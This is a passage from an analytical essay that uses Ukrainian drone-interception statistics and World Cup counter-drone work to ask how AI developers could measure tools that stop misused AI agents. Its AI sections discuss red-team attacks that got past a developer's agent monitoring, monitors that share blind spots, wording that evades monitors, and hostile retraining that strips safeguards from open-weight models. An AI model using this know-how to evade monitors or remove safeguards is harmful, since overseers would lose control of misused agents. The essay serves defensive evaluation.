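Ukraine's air force reports on its own work. It has reason to look effective but also to look short of weapons, so it isn't obvious which way any bias runs. Its spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, warned in Espreso's report that "you can't rely only on statistics".

Outside analysts get similar results for October 2025. Welsch counts 1,077 drones not intercepted. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 989. *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the hit rate for Shaheds, Russia's main long-range attack drones, at close to 20 per cent. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the analysts probably started from much the same Ukrainian announcements. Their figures also sometimes differ. Of 5,131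 launches in December 2025, Anokhin counts 886 drones getting through, while Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* reports 987, from a later issue of the *Monitor*.

In every month of Anokhin's table, the number of drones he calls "hits" equals launches minus interceptions. A drone that crashed unnoticed in a field would therefore count as a hit, which makes the defence look worse than it was.

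Suppressed drones could cause an error in the other direction. Kabachynskyi writes in *Why Even Shooting Down 26,000 Russian Threats Isn't Enough* that some Shaheds vanish from radar without being shot down. The air force lists them as "location lost", and Kabachynskyi credits electronic warfare. This is probably right for most of them, but a drone can also disappear from radar by flying low. Suppose 2,000 of the drones Ukraine counted as stopped in October 2025 were in this category, and 5 per cent of those had flown on. Leakage would rise by 100 drones, or nearly a tenth, while the interception rate would fall by only two percentage points.

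Decoys also make the success rate harder to interpret. Of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones Russia launched in December 2025, official figures class about 3,065 as strike drones, and the rest were decoys. Anokhin says the decoys' main purpose is to distract and exhaust the air defences. Shooting down a decoy raises the defenders' success rate, even though the ammunition they spend on it serves that purpose.

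Anokhin also divides the 886 hits by the number of strike drones alone, which raises the hit rate from 17 per cent to about 29 per cent. This is a worst case, because it assumes that no decoys got through. If decoys and strike drones got through equally often, about 530 of the 886 were strike drones. The interception rate for strike drones was probably between 71 and 83 per cent, or higher if defenders recognised some decoys and let them go.

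Success rates depend heavily on what is counted, as two official Ukrainian reports for October 2026 show. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives 6,473 Shaheds launched and 4,859 destroyed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller-driven attack drones and decoys and 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds, a total of 7,143 interceptions. The ministry's list includes decoys and a cheaper type of drone, the Gerbera, which probably explains most of the difference. Dividing the ministry's interceptions by the armed forces' launches would give a success rate of 110 per cent.

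Even a consistent average can hide the main weakness, which here is against jet-powered drones. The armed forces' figures for that month give an overall success rate of 75 per cent, with 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds stopped but only 66 per cent of jet-powered ones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet-powered drones got past the defences in one week in late November, compared with roughly 70 others. Results also vary from one attack to the next. Anokhin puts the share getting through at 4.8 per cent on the night of 26 December 2025, when Russia launched 519 drones, and at 45 per cent on 11 December. He thinks one reason for the successful strikes is that many targets are close to the front or the border, so the drones spend less time in the air. The national average can therefore overstate how well those places are protected.

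### How layers combine

Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones, which cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy put their average success rate at 68 per cent. This is probably the share of interception attempts that succeed, so it would leave out every Russian drone that no crew was in a position to attack.

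The average also depends heavily on who uses the interceptors. By April 2026 the air force had more than 300 interceptor crews. Romanenko (2026), in *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception*, reports that 66 of them had each shot down more than ten Shaheds over the year, while 170 had shot down none. Ihnat replied that many crews were still training or waiting for equipment. This is a fair explanation, but it means that buying interceptors is not enough to achieve the 68 per cent rate.

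A tool that misses a third of its targets can still be very useful as one layer among several. Suppose that two layers each stop 70 per cent of drones, and that a drone's chance of getting past one doesn't affect its chance of getting past the other. Of 100 drones, 30 get past the first layer. The second stops 21 of these, and nine remain. Together the layers stop 91 per cent:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

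The result is worse if both layers fail for the same reason. Suppose 20 of the 100 drones fly too low for the radar that both layers rely on. Each layer stops 70 of the 80 visible drones, so a 70 per cent success rate is accurate for each. But the 20 low-flying drones escape both layers, along with about one of the others. Together the layers stop about 79 per cent, and more than twice as many drones get through as the simple calculation predicts.

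Shared weaknesses like this are common. Ihnat says that interceptor crews can do almost nothing without radar. Welsch describes attacks in which drones and missiles converge on a few targets from several directions while decoys distract the defenders, which strains every layer at once. Layers can also weaken each other. According to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security warned before the 2026 World Cup that uncoordinated counter-drone systems could interfere with one another. For instance, one agency's jammer might disrupt another's radio network.

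Layers with different weaknesses can do better than the simple calculation predicts. A jammer and a net might each stop only part of a mixed attack, but the net can catch the fibre-optic drones that the jammer can't affect. An AI developer should also choose layers with different weaknesses. Two monitors that read the same logs, or run on the same underlying model, are likely to miss the same agents. A bank that checks payments for itself sees different evidence and may catch some of what both monitors missed.

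### Careless pilots at the World Cup

The World Cup gave American police their largest test of counter-drone equipment over cities. The FAA closed the airspace around stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites. By 15 July the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). After the tournament, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) reported that more than 700 drones were seized across 11 host cities.

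Dividing 700 by 1,600 gives about 44 per cent, but this is not an interception rate. *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that officers took some drones from people's hands and stopped others in the air. A drone that officers took before it flew might never have been counted as a detection. The other 900 or so didn't necessarily get past the defences, since a drone whose pilot landed it and left would count as a detection but not a seizure. Officials told DroneDJ (2026) that they had dealt with more than 300 drones without using force, but did not say exactly how.

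CSIS says that very few of the 500 or more drones the FBI had seized by early July were hostile, and describes the most likely threat as "carelessness at volume". In The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026), Ana Healander, whose company supplied airspace software in Kansas City, says that high-risk activity was "a small slice of the total". Some of the drones there belonged to broadcasters and emergency services with permission to fly, but more belonged to commercial and recreational pilots who hadn't checked the restrictions.

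The figures are good evidence that police can control careless pilots, which matters because a drone falling on a crowd can hurt people whatever its pilot intended. The figures don't show much about how police would fare against a determined attacker, who would try to avoid the sensors and, if successful, would be missing from both totals. An attacker could also choose a drone that most of the equipment can't stop. One system that CSIS describes lands a drone by reading its control link, so it can't stop a drone that has no such link. Another fires a net, but it was the only physical interceptor among the systems that officials publicly chose.

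The most serious known plot of those weeks did not test the equipment. Prosecutors charged five men with planning to fly drones carrying explosives at a martial arts event at the White House on 14 June. Investigators learned of the plot four days before the event and stopped it, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). The FBI's director later reported no major security incidents during the tournament, but if nobody attacked a match, the result would have been the same with poor defences. Stopping one attacker wouldn't have shown that the defences were good either, because a defence that fails half the time will still stop a single attacker half the time.

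Success rates also leave out places with no defence. CSIS reports that stadiums and other venues had asked federal agencies for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Those 77 deployments did nothing for the other venues, however well they went. An AI developer's figures similarly cover the agents that use its servers but leave out those running on downloaded models.

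### Account bans and simulated attacks

The closest equivalent to the World Cup seizures is the number of accounts a developer bans. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported almost eight times the second-half figure.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
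|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The increase could mean that Anthropic got better at finding misuse, applied its rules more strictly, or had more customers and more misuse to find. It could also mean that bans were working badly. If a banned operator opens ten new accounts and Anthropic bans them all, the total rises by ten, but the same person may still be active.

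The count also includes bans for reasons other than misuse, which under Anthropic's current description include breaches of its commercial terms and its rules on which countries it serves. Nor does a ban show that the company prevented any harm. A drone that defenders shoot down has usually not reached its target, but an operator may have already done the harm before losing the account.

Most importantly, a count of bans can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many accounts were misused. Russia's air defence figures have the same problem. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry said it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026. Neither country publishes how many drones Ukraine launched, so the figure is compatible with almost any interception rate. Owl Insight considers the figure heavily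 manipulated, partly because pictures on social media show drones hitting their targets. But such pictures could exist even if the count were accurate, because it doesn't include drones that got through.

Anthropic has published one figure that comes closer to a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, citing the company's filing for its stock market listing, that customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This suggests that a good deal of rule-breaking went on long enough for Anthropic to earn money from it. But revenue is a poor measure of harm, since one criminal with a cheap subscription might do more damage than a large company that broke a licensing term.

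Case studies can't fill the gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it presents as notable rather than typical. Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case, but the report couldn't include operations that the company never noticed.

A company that tests its monitoring with simulated attacks knows how many attacks it made, so it can calculate the share that the monitoring caught. In the ten trials that Axios described, Anthropic's monitoring caught eight of the 40 attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never, so on average it must have caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks per trial. Because a real attack happens once, this average is a better guide to it than the 50 per cent of attacks that the monitoring caught at least once.

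The result also shows that adding identical layers can provide little extra protection. If the misses had been independent, even a monitor with a 23 per cent success rate would have missed only about three of the 40 attacks in all ten trials. Anthropic's monitor missed 20 in all ten, so running it again would probably do little to catch them. The attacks were specially designed and the test concerned Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the rate may not apply to ordinary misuse of current models.

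The third premise therefore has much less support for agents than for drones. Ukraine's figures are imperfect, but they show that its defences stop most of the drones launched at it. Outside tests, no comparable figure exists for misused agents.

### Figures a developer could publish

A developer that wanted outsiders to judge its disabling tools would have to publish five things. The first is detection time, measured from the agent's first harmful action. Measuring from the first alert that staff took seriously makes a slow response look fast, as OpenAI's record in the Hugging Face incident shows. The developer should report the slowest cases alongside the average, since an agent that goes unnoticed for two months may do more harm than many that staff catch within an hour.

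The time to stop an agent should be measured from detection until the last known copy has stopped. Outsiders also need to know how long the agent takes to do damage. World Cup officials had roughly 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do. Stopping an agent within an hour may be quick enough if it is slowly searching a company's network, but too late if it has already sent a payment.

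Leakage is the hardest to measure because the total number of harmful agents is unknown. One way to estimate it is for the developer to have testers run 200 harmful agents through ordinary accounts without warning the staff who monitor those accounts. If the staff miss 40, the interception rate is 80 per cent for agents of that kind.

The other way is to compare the developer's detections with reports from victims. Suppose the developer finds 300 harmful accounts, victims report 100, and 60 are on both lists. The developer has found 60 per cent of the accounts that victims reported. If it found the same share of all harmful accounts, there are about 500 in total and it missed 200. The true total is probably higher, because an agent that hides well from the developer may also hide from its victims.

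Wrongful stops are also hard to count from appeals alone. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but only about 3.5 per cent of bans led to an appeal, and some honest users may have given up or moved to another company. A developer could get a better estimate by having separate staff review a random sample of its bans.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies content moderation figures that the law already requires the company to supply on standard templates. Similar templates for agents would make it harder for developers to choose the definitions that suit them best.

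Finally, a developer should publish results against an opponent who knows how the tool works. The text that Lee and colleagues hid on web pages halted far fewer agents when operators had told the agents to ignore such orders, and a test against unsuspecting operators would have missed this. Axios reports that the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. This is the right kind of test, but a list of vulnerabilities isn't a success rate. Outsiders would also need to know how many attacks METR tried, how many succeeded, and whether they still worked after the patches to judge the system.

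## How operators adapt, and how quickly

The fourth premise is that a disabling tool still works after operators adapt to it. Ukraine's air defence is the best test of this premise. Its interception rate fell, recovered and fell again between early 2025 and late 2026, and analysts can date most of the changes in equipment and tactics that caused those swings.

### Ukraine's interception rate since February 2025

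The longest monthly series of interception rates comes from the *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, which Kyiv Dialogue publishes with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. Ukraine stopped 98 per cent of Russia's long-range drones in February 2025 but only 80 per cent in October, which Kyiv Dialogue calls the worst figure since the start of 2024. The rate fluctuated for two months, then climbed to 90 per cent in March 2026. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the defence ministry credited new air defence systems and improvements to proven ones.

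The recovery peaked in May. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) puts the July rate at 86.8 per cent. *Sitrep for Sept. 3-7, 2026* (Conflict Intelligence Team, 2026), by a group of researchers who follow the war, puts the August rate at 83 per cent.

| Month | Interception rate | Drones that got through |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 98% | – |
| September 2025 | 87% | – |
| October 2025 | 80% | 1,077 |
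| November 2025 | 84% | 884 |
| December 2025 | 81% | 987 |
| March 2026 | 90% | – |
| April 2026 | 89% | 722 |
| May 2026 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June 2026 | 90.1% | 571 |
| July 2026 | 86.8% | about 640 |
| August 2026 | 83% | – |
| October 2026 | 75% | 1,614 |
| November 2026 | 82.3% | 1,137 |

The last two rows don't belong to the same series as the rest. The October figure comes from the Armed Forces of Ukraine and covers only Shahed-type drones, while the November figure is Owl Insight's tally of the air force's daily reports. Owl Insight's figures imply 5,984 launches in October, 489 fewer than the armed forces reported, so the apparent improvement in November is partly due to the change of source. Even so, more drones got through in November 2026 than in October 2025, because Russia launched about a fifth more of them.

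Some published interception rates are higher than any in the table after February 2025. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) says that rates peaked at around 95 per cent in the spring. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* gives 95 per cent as the defence ministry's target and 91.5 per cent as the actual figure for May. In November, UNN's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* (2026) reported that Ukraine was stopping 95 to 99 per cent of attack drones, excluding jet-powered ones. But the armed forces' figure for conventional Shaheds in October was 89 per cent, and Owl Insight's November totals also give 89 per cent for drones without jet engines. The higher claims probably cover only good nights or good units.

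### Decoys, massed launches and new routes

Russia succeeded in autumn 2025 without launching more drones. CSIS found that launches had levelled off at roughly 5,000 a month since May, and Russia used 6 per cent fewer in October than in September. Kyiv Dialogue reports that Russia changed its plan of attack, using more missiles and focusing more on the energy system.

Decoys made up 38 per cent of the long-range drones Russia launched in November 2025, according to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XI*. Most were Gerberas, a cheap model that Russia at first used only to draw fire. Conflict Intelligence Team says Russia began fitting some of them with warheads around September 2025, so a crew that recognised a Gerbera could no longer safely let it pass. Owl Insight thinks few of the drones launched in November 2026 were pure decoys.

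Massed launches lost their value within about nine months. Since autumn 2025 Russia has sent two to four large waves a month, at first with more than 400 drones each and by June 2026 with more than 600. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, finds that Ukraine stopped between 93 and 96 per cent of the drones in three of the biggest attacks of June and July, a higher share than on quieter nights with scattered targets. Those attacks fell mainly on Kyiv, which probably has stronger defences than most places. Welsch also finds that Russia tends to change its pattern of attack every three to six months.

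Russia also changed its drones' routes. In 2025 they often reached western Ukraine by flying close to the Moldovan and Romanian borders. By spring 2026 Ukraine was frequently catching them over the Black Sea, although interceptor pilots find it hard to keep their bearings above open water, especially in fog. In June the Ukrainian air force suspected that Russia was sending more Shaheds to the front line instead, where they are harder to intercept. Diverted drones may drop out of statistics on attacks against cities, which would distort how busy those cities' defences appear.

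Russia's most damaging change was to fire more missiles as its drones became less effective. It fired 376 cruise and ballistic missiles in July 2026, the most in any month since 2022. The amount of explosive that got past Ukraine's defences more than doubled in a month, to roughly 87,000 kilograms, although Ukraine was still stopping 87 per cent of the drones. Drones accounted for only 28 per cent of that total, compared with about 40 per cent in 2025. Similarly, a developer that tracks only how many of its own agents it stops could fail to notice if the people it blocks are doing as much harm with another company's model.

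### Cheap interceptors and then jets

Ukraine's recovery owed a lot to interceptor drones. Engineers developed one of them, the Octopus, in 2024 and planned to begin mass production in February 2025. Bureaucratic and legal obstacles delayed it until mid-November, according to Welsch, and the interception rate fell from 98 per cent to the low 80s in those nine months. Interceptors made a difference quickly once they arrived in numbers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 per cent between February and March 2026, and the overall interception rate reached 90 per cent in March.

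Russia was already trying to attack the defenders. On 1 December 2025, Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, posted about an air-to-air missile found on a downed Shahed, evidently meant for the planes and helicopters that hunt drones. An attacking drone could also carry a jammer to cut an interceptor off from its pilot. The Octopus's designers made it resistant to electronic warfare, which should make that tactic less effective.

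Flying faster was more effective. A propeller-driven Geran-2, the Russian-built Shahed, flies at up to about 185 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600 km/h. An interceptor built to chase down a Geran-2 can't catch the jet-powered models that way. A Ukrainian military researcher counted 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 and 1,400 in roughly the first half of 2026 (Defence Blog, *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*, 2026). Harasym and colleagues count about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. By August, jet-powered drones made up as much as two-thirds of some attacks (Rozouvan, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, 2026).

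Ukraine had plenty of warning about Russia's jet-powered drones. Welsch dates the first sightings of the Geran-4 to summer 2025 and its serial production to January 2026. An engineer on one of Ukraine's interceptor programmes told Kyiv Independent that the slow introduction of jets had given designers time to prepare, and that his team already had prototypes fast enough to engage them. Harasym and colleagues say that Ukraine's political and military leaders failed to foresee the change. Both accounts could be right, since a prototype gives no protection until it is deployed. The first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August, after Russia had already more than quadrupled its monthly jet launches. *Euronews' Deutsch-ukrainische Abfangdrohne schießt russische Jet-Drohne ab (2026)* reported on 23 November that a German-Ukrainian interceptor had shot down its first jet.

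Ukraine is catching up with Russia's jet drones, though more slowly than the headlines suggest. NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) covers a single day, 7 October. Later that month, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported rates of around 80 per cent for some units, while Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (2026) gave a much lower figure for one common model. Monthly figures are a better guide. Ukraine stopped just over 60 per cent of jets around the start of September, 66 per cent in October and 73 per cent in November (2,062 of the 2,809 that Owl Insight counted).

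Russia has also had trouble keeping pace. Conflict Intelligence Team cites a report that Russia expected jets to make up about 80 per cent of its attack drones by November, but by Owl Insight's count they made up 44 per cent. One reason may be the supply and cost of engines. China had supplied only about 3,000, roughly a sixth of what Russian production needed, and Russian-made jet engines cost much more than the piston engines they replace.

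### Substitutes for Starlink and for radio

Russian units began replacing Starlink within days of losing it, but the replacements were worse. TWZ quotes a Russian military blogger who said that a dish from the state-linked company Gazprom worked but was, "to put it mildly", slower. Another blogger listed older methods that troops might have to return to, including Wi-Fi relays, cables and digital radios that carry only small packets of data. Some soldiers appealed to the public for money to buy equipment.

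These accounts come from the first week, and bloggers who wanted a Russian satellite network had a reason to emphasize the shortages. Later reports suggest that Russia found several partial substitutes for steering drones at long range, but none that worked as well everywhere. In November 2025, before the cutoff, some Geran-2s were already receiving commands by radio from occupied Ukraine. By June 2026, Welsch was describing modified Shaheds with 4G modems and foreign SIM cards, which let pilots change the drones' course over mobile phone networks. This works only where there is coverage, and the phone companies can try to block it.

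A strike on 4 September shows how precise such control might be. A Russian drone flew through the office window of the acting head of Ukraine's security service in Kyiv. Beskrestnov suggested that a Russian agent had set up an internet-connected relay station in the area. He based this partly on the absence of other Russian drones nearby to relay the signal. Nobody has confirmed his explanation. If he is right, Russia regained much of the accuracy it had with Starlink, but for one target and only by getting a person and equipment into the enemy's capital.

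At the front, both armies switched many of their drones from radio to fibre-optic cable in response to jamming. Russia's Molniya drone used several control links within a year. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) covered its use with Starlink in December 2025. Russia lost that link in February, and by November 2026 cable-guided versions were flying in growing numbers, though without Starlink's long range.

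Operators have also adapted to attacks on navigation. Ukraine's Lima system sends false satellite coordinates that place receivers in the Peruvian capital. On 3 September a car's dashboard camera in Kyiv recorded its position as Lima while an undamaged jet-powered drone dived onto the road ahead. Conflict Intelligence Team says this proves that spoofing was active nearby, but not that it brought the drone down. The group also reports that the system has not proved effective against Shaheds with a Kometa antenna, which is designed to reject interference. Russia still gets advanced antennas of this kind from China despite export restrictions.

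### What it costs to shoot down a drone

Interceptor drones are cheap enough for defenders to keep using, which makes operators' adaptation matter more. Welsch gives a production cost of about $2,000 for the Sting, a popular Ukrainian model, and the Kyiv Independent gives $2,300. Other estimates for interceptors run from $3,000 to $5,000. Some interceptors miss, so the cost per drone destroyed is higher. At the 68 per cent success rate President Zelenskyy has quoted, it is about $3,400 for a $2,300 interceptor and $7,400 for a $5,000 one.

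Estimates of the target's cost vary much more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies put a Shahed at about $35,000 in an early 2025 analysis, while leaked documents on Russia's original deal with Iran gave a price of $193,000 each for a large order. The lower figure is probably closer to what Russia pays now that it builds them in bulk. Even at that price, the defender spends between a tenth and a fifth of what the attacker does on each drone destroyed, not counting radar, training and the many crews that have not yet hit a drone.

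Jet-powered drones cost Russia more to build, and the engineer who spoke to Kyiv Independent said his faster prototype interceptors cost little more than those already in production. But using one American Patriot interceptor to shoot down a Banderol, Russia's small jet-powered cruise missile, would cost Ukraine about ten times what the Banderol cost Russia. Firing might still be right, because this comparison leaves out the damage the Banderol would have done.

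### How quickly each side improves

The dates allow a rough comparison of how long each side took to answer the other.

| Change | Answer | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Russia flies a fast drone on Starlink, 15 January 2026 | SpaceX blocks most Russian terminals, 5 February | 3 weeks |
| SpaceX blocks the terminals, 5 February | Slower replacements reach Russian units, from 9 February | 4 days |
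| Russia changes its pattern of attack, October 2025 | Ukraine's interception rate returns to 90%, March 2026 | 5 months |
| Ukraine uses interceptors on a large scale, March 2026 | Russia uses jets on a large scale, July | 4 months |
| Russia uses jets on a large scale, July 2026 | Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor enters service, 21 August | 7 weeks |

These intervals depend on what counts as a response. Ukraine's first jet interceptor arrived in seven weeks, but after four months a quarter of jets were still getting through. Work on some of the responses had also begun before the problem appeared. Still, the table suggests that a company can withdraw a service in weeks, while anything that has to be manufactured takes months.

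If opponents keep adapting, a tool's success rate on its first day matters less than how often its makers can improve it. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of harmful agents when new, loses 10 percentage points a month as operators learn to avoid it, and returns to 90 per cent with every update. Its average rate is

average = 90 − (10 × months between updates) ÷ 2

A developer that updates its detector every six months catches 60 per cent of rogue agents on average, and one that updates every month catches 85 per cent, though both began with equally good detectors. In practice, detection rates are unlikely to fall so regularly between updates. The calculation also assumes that each update fully restores the detector, and Ukraine has not managed a full recovery against jet-powered drones.

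A buyer comparing two disabling tools should ask how quickly each supplier responded to the last successful evasion, because a single success rate doesn't measure that. Each supplier could publish the date it learned of the evasion and the date the repaired tool was running.

### Private testing and instant updates

Attackers can test ways past a defence more easily in software than with drones. To find out whether a new drone design works, Russia has to fly it over Ukraine and risk losing it. Welsch says Russia uses some Shaheds to study Ukrainian electronic warfare, but it loses a drone each time and gives the defenders wreckage to study. Somebody with a copy of a detector, or of an open-weight model that contains a safeguard, can privately try thousands of variations, and the defender sees only the one that works.

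Others can then copy a working method for free. Drone owners, by contrast, had to buy Coptersafe's modification to get around DJI's geofences, and Russia had to wait for engines for its jets. If a criminal finds wording that gets an agent past a monitor and posts it, every reader can use it immediately. The instruction that defeats Lee and colleagues' hidden web text is short enough to send in a message.

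However, popular methods are easier for developers to detect, because developers can read the same forums as attackers and thousands of users leave thousands of traces in the developer's records. The methods that last longest are probably those that a few careful operators keep to themselves. Keeping a method private limits the total harm it does, but not the harm any one of those operators can do.

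Hosting a model gives its developer two large advantages. The developer can keep its detectors on its own servers, so an opponent can test against them only by opening accounts and misbehaving, risking a ban each time. It can also update the defence for every customer at once, within hours of finding a better monitor, whereas Ukraine had to build interceptors, deliver them and train crews.

That advantage depends on the developer acting promptly, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in. Customers may also resist sudden updates, because an update that catches more criminals can break honest customers' agents, and a cautious company will want to test it first. Hosted defences can also weaken for reasons unrelated to hostile customers. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

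A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model but can't update the copies people have already downloaded, and an operator who wants the old behaviour will keep the old file. A model that is dangerous this year may still be much less so in three years, because it doesn't improve by itself, while the banks and networks it might attack can improve their defences. This helps only if nobody releases a more capable open-weight model in the meantime, and at present somebody does every few months.

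### Whether safeguards in open-weight models last

A developer gets only one chance to protect an open-weight model, so the safeguards have to survive whatever users later do to it, including further training. Most don't last long. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards, which developers add after a model's main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. Bollinger and colleagues and the House committees present evidence on modified models that supports the same conclusion.

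Claims of greater durability need careful checking. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined published defences that were supposed to withstand retraining, and found that small changes to the test could make a seemingly durable defence fail. Testing against one fixed opponent can therefore overstate how durable a defence is. The problem is worse for open-weight models because a real opponent can keep trying for as long as they like.

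O'Brien and colleagues had more success by removing material related to biological weapons from the training data, so that the model had no hidden knowledge to recover. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The result is encouraging for a narrow set of dangers. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and an opponent with more money could train for longer. A more serious problem for agents is that the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, which is one of the first things an operator gives an agent. Filtering would also be much harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, because many customers want models for programming, and a model without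 knowledge of software flaws programs poorly.

None of these safeguards is fully a disabling tool, because the developer still can't stop a particular agent. The best of them make a model less useful to some of the people who would misuse it. The safeguards also have to work without the monthly repairs that kept Ukraine's defences near 90 per cent.

### Faster detection and repair

Defenders can use AI too, and some kinds of defensive work have improved very quickly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the semi-final in 2024, the competing systems found 37 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 25 per cent. In the final a year later, they found 86 per cent and repaired 68 per cent. These results are good evidence of how fast such systems can improve. They are little evidence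 of how well they perform today, because the flaws were artificial and the models behind the systems are now old.

A developer also has the advantage of having its strongest model before anyone else does. It can use that model to look for weaknesses in its own monitoring, or give access to the companies whose software an attacker would target. About five months passed between Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview and the report that Zhipu's open-weight model could build attacks about as well. Defenders could use that time to find and fix flaws before most attackers had comparable help. Ukraine had about as long between the start of large-scale interceptor use and the arrival of jets in large numbers, but used too little of that time to prepare for them.

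The value of a head start depends on the slowest step, which for most software is installation. An AI system may find a flaw in minutes and write the repair in an hour, but the repair protects only the machines whose owners install it. A cloud company can install it overnight, while a hospital that takes a year to update its equipment would still be exposed seven months after attackers had caught up.

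## Mistaken targets and harm to bystanders

A disabling tool that its maker keeps up to date can still stop the wrong target, or stop the right one and hurt somebody nearby. The fifth premise is that this harm, plus any from deliberate abuse of the tool, stays smaller than the harm the tool prevents. Drone defences have a longer record of accidents than AI defences do. Two of the best-documented accidents happened about two weeks apart near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026.

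### A balloon and a friendly drone near El Paso

In the first accident, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser at what it believed was a drug cartel's drone. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues report in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* that the Pentagon had lent CBP the laser. The FAA had not finished assessing the risk to airliners and was due to discuss it with the Pentagon on 20 February. Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace around El Paso for ten days, until just after that meeting. It reopened the airspace about eight hours later.

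The closure of El Paso's airspace probably did more harm than the laser. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. El Paso's mayor learned of the closure only after the FAA had announced it.

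Accounts conflict over what the laser hit. An official told NPR that CBP had shot down an object that now appeared to be a mylar party balloon. One source told Muntean and colleagues that the laser hit four balloons, while sources told CBS News that it hit one, according to The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff*. Funk and Toropin (2026) write in *Our heads are exploding* that "nothing was hit". The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the agencies had stopped a cartel drone.

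Duffy's version is the least convincing, because drones cross that border more than a thousand times a month without closing an airport. The balloon account is more plausible, since officials gave it to several news organisations, but they spoke anonymously and some may have spoken to more than one of them. It remains unclear whether the shot hit anything.

The second accident is less disputed. On 25 February, or the 26th by some accounts, the US military used the same type of laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The drone belonged to CBP, which had not told the Pentagon it would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time the closure affected no commercial flights.

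A better camera might have distinguished a balloon from a drone, but it would not have saved CBP's drone. The military needed to know who was flying it, and would have found out by making a phone call. AI developers can make the same mistake. If a bank hires a security firm to attack its systems with AI agents, the developer's monitors will detect activity that looks much like a real attack. The developer needs some way to learn that the bank has agreed to the test.

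### Safety checks that ignore who owns the drone

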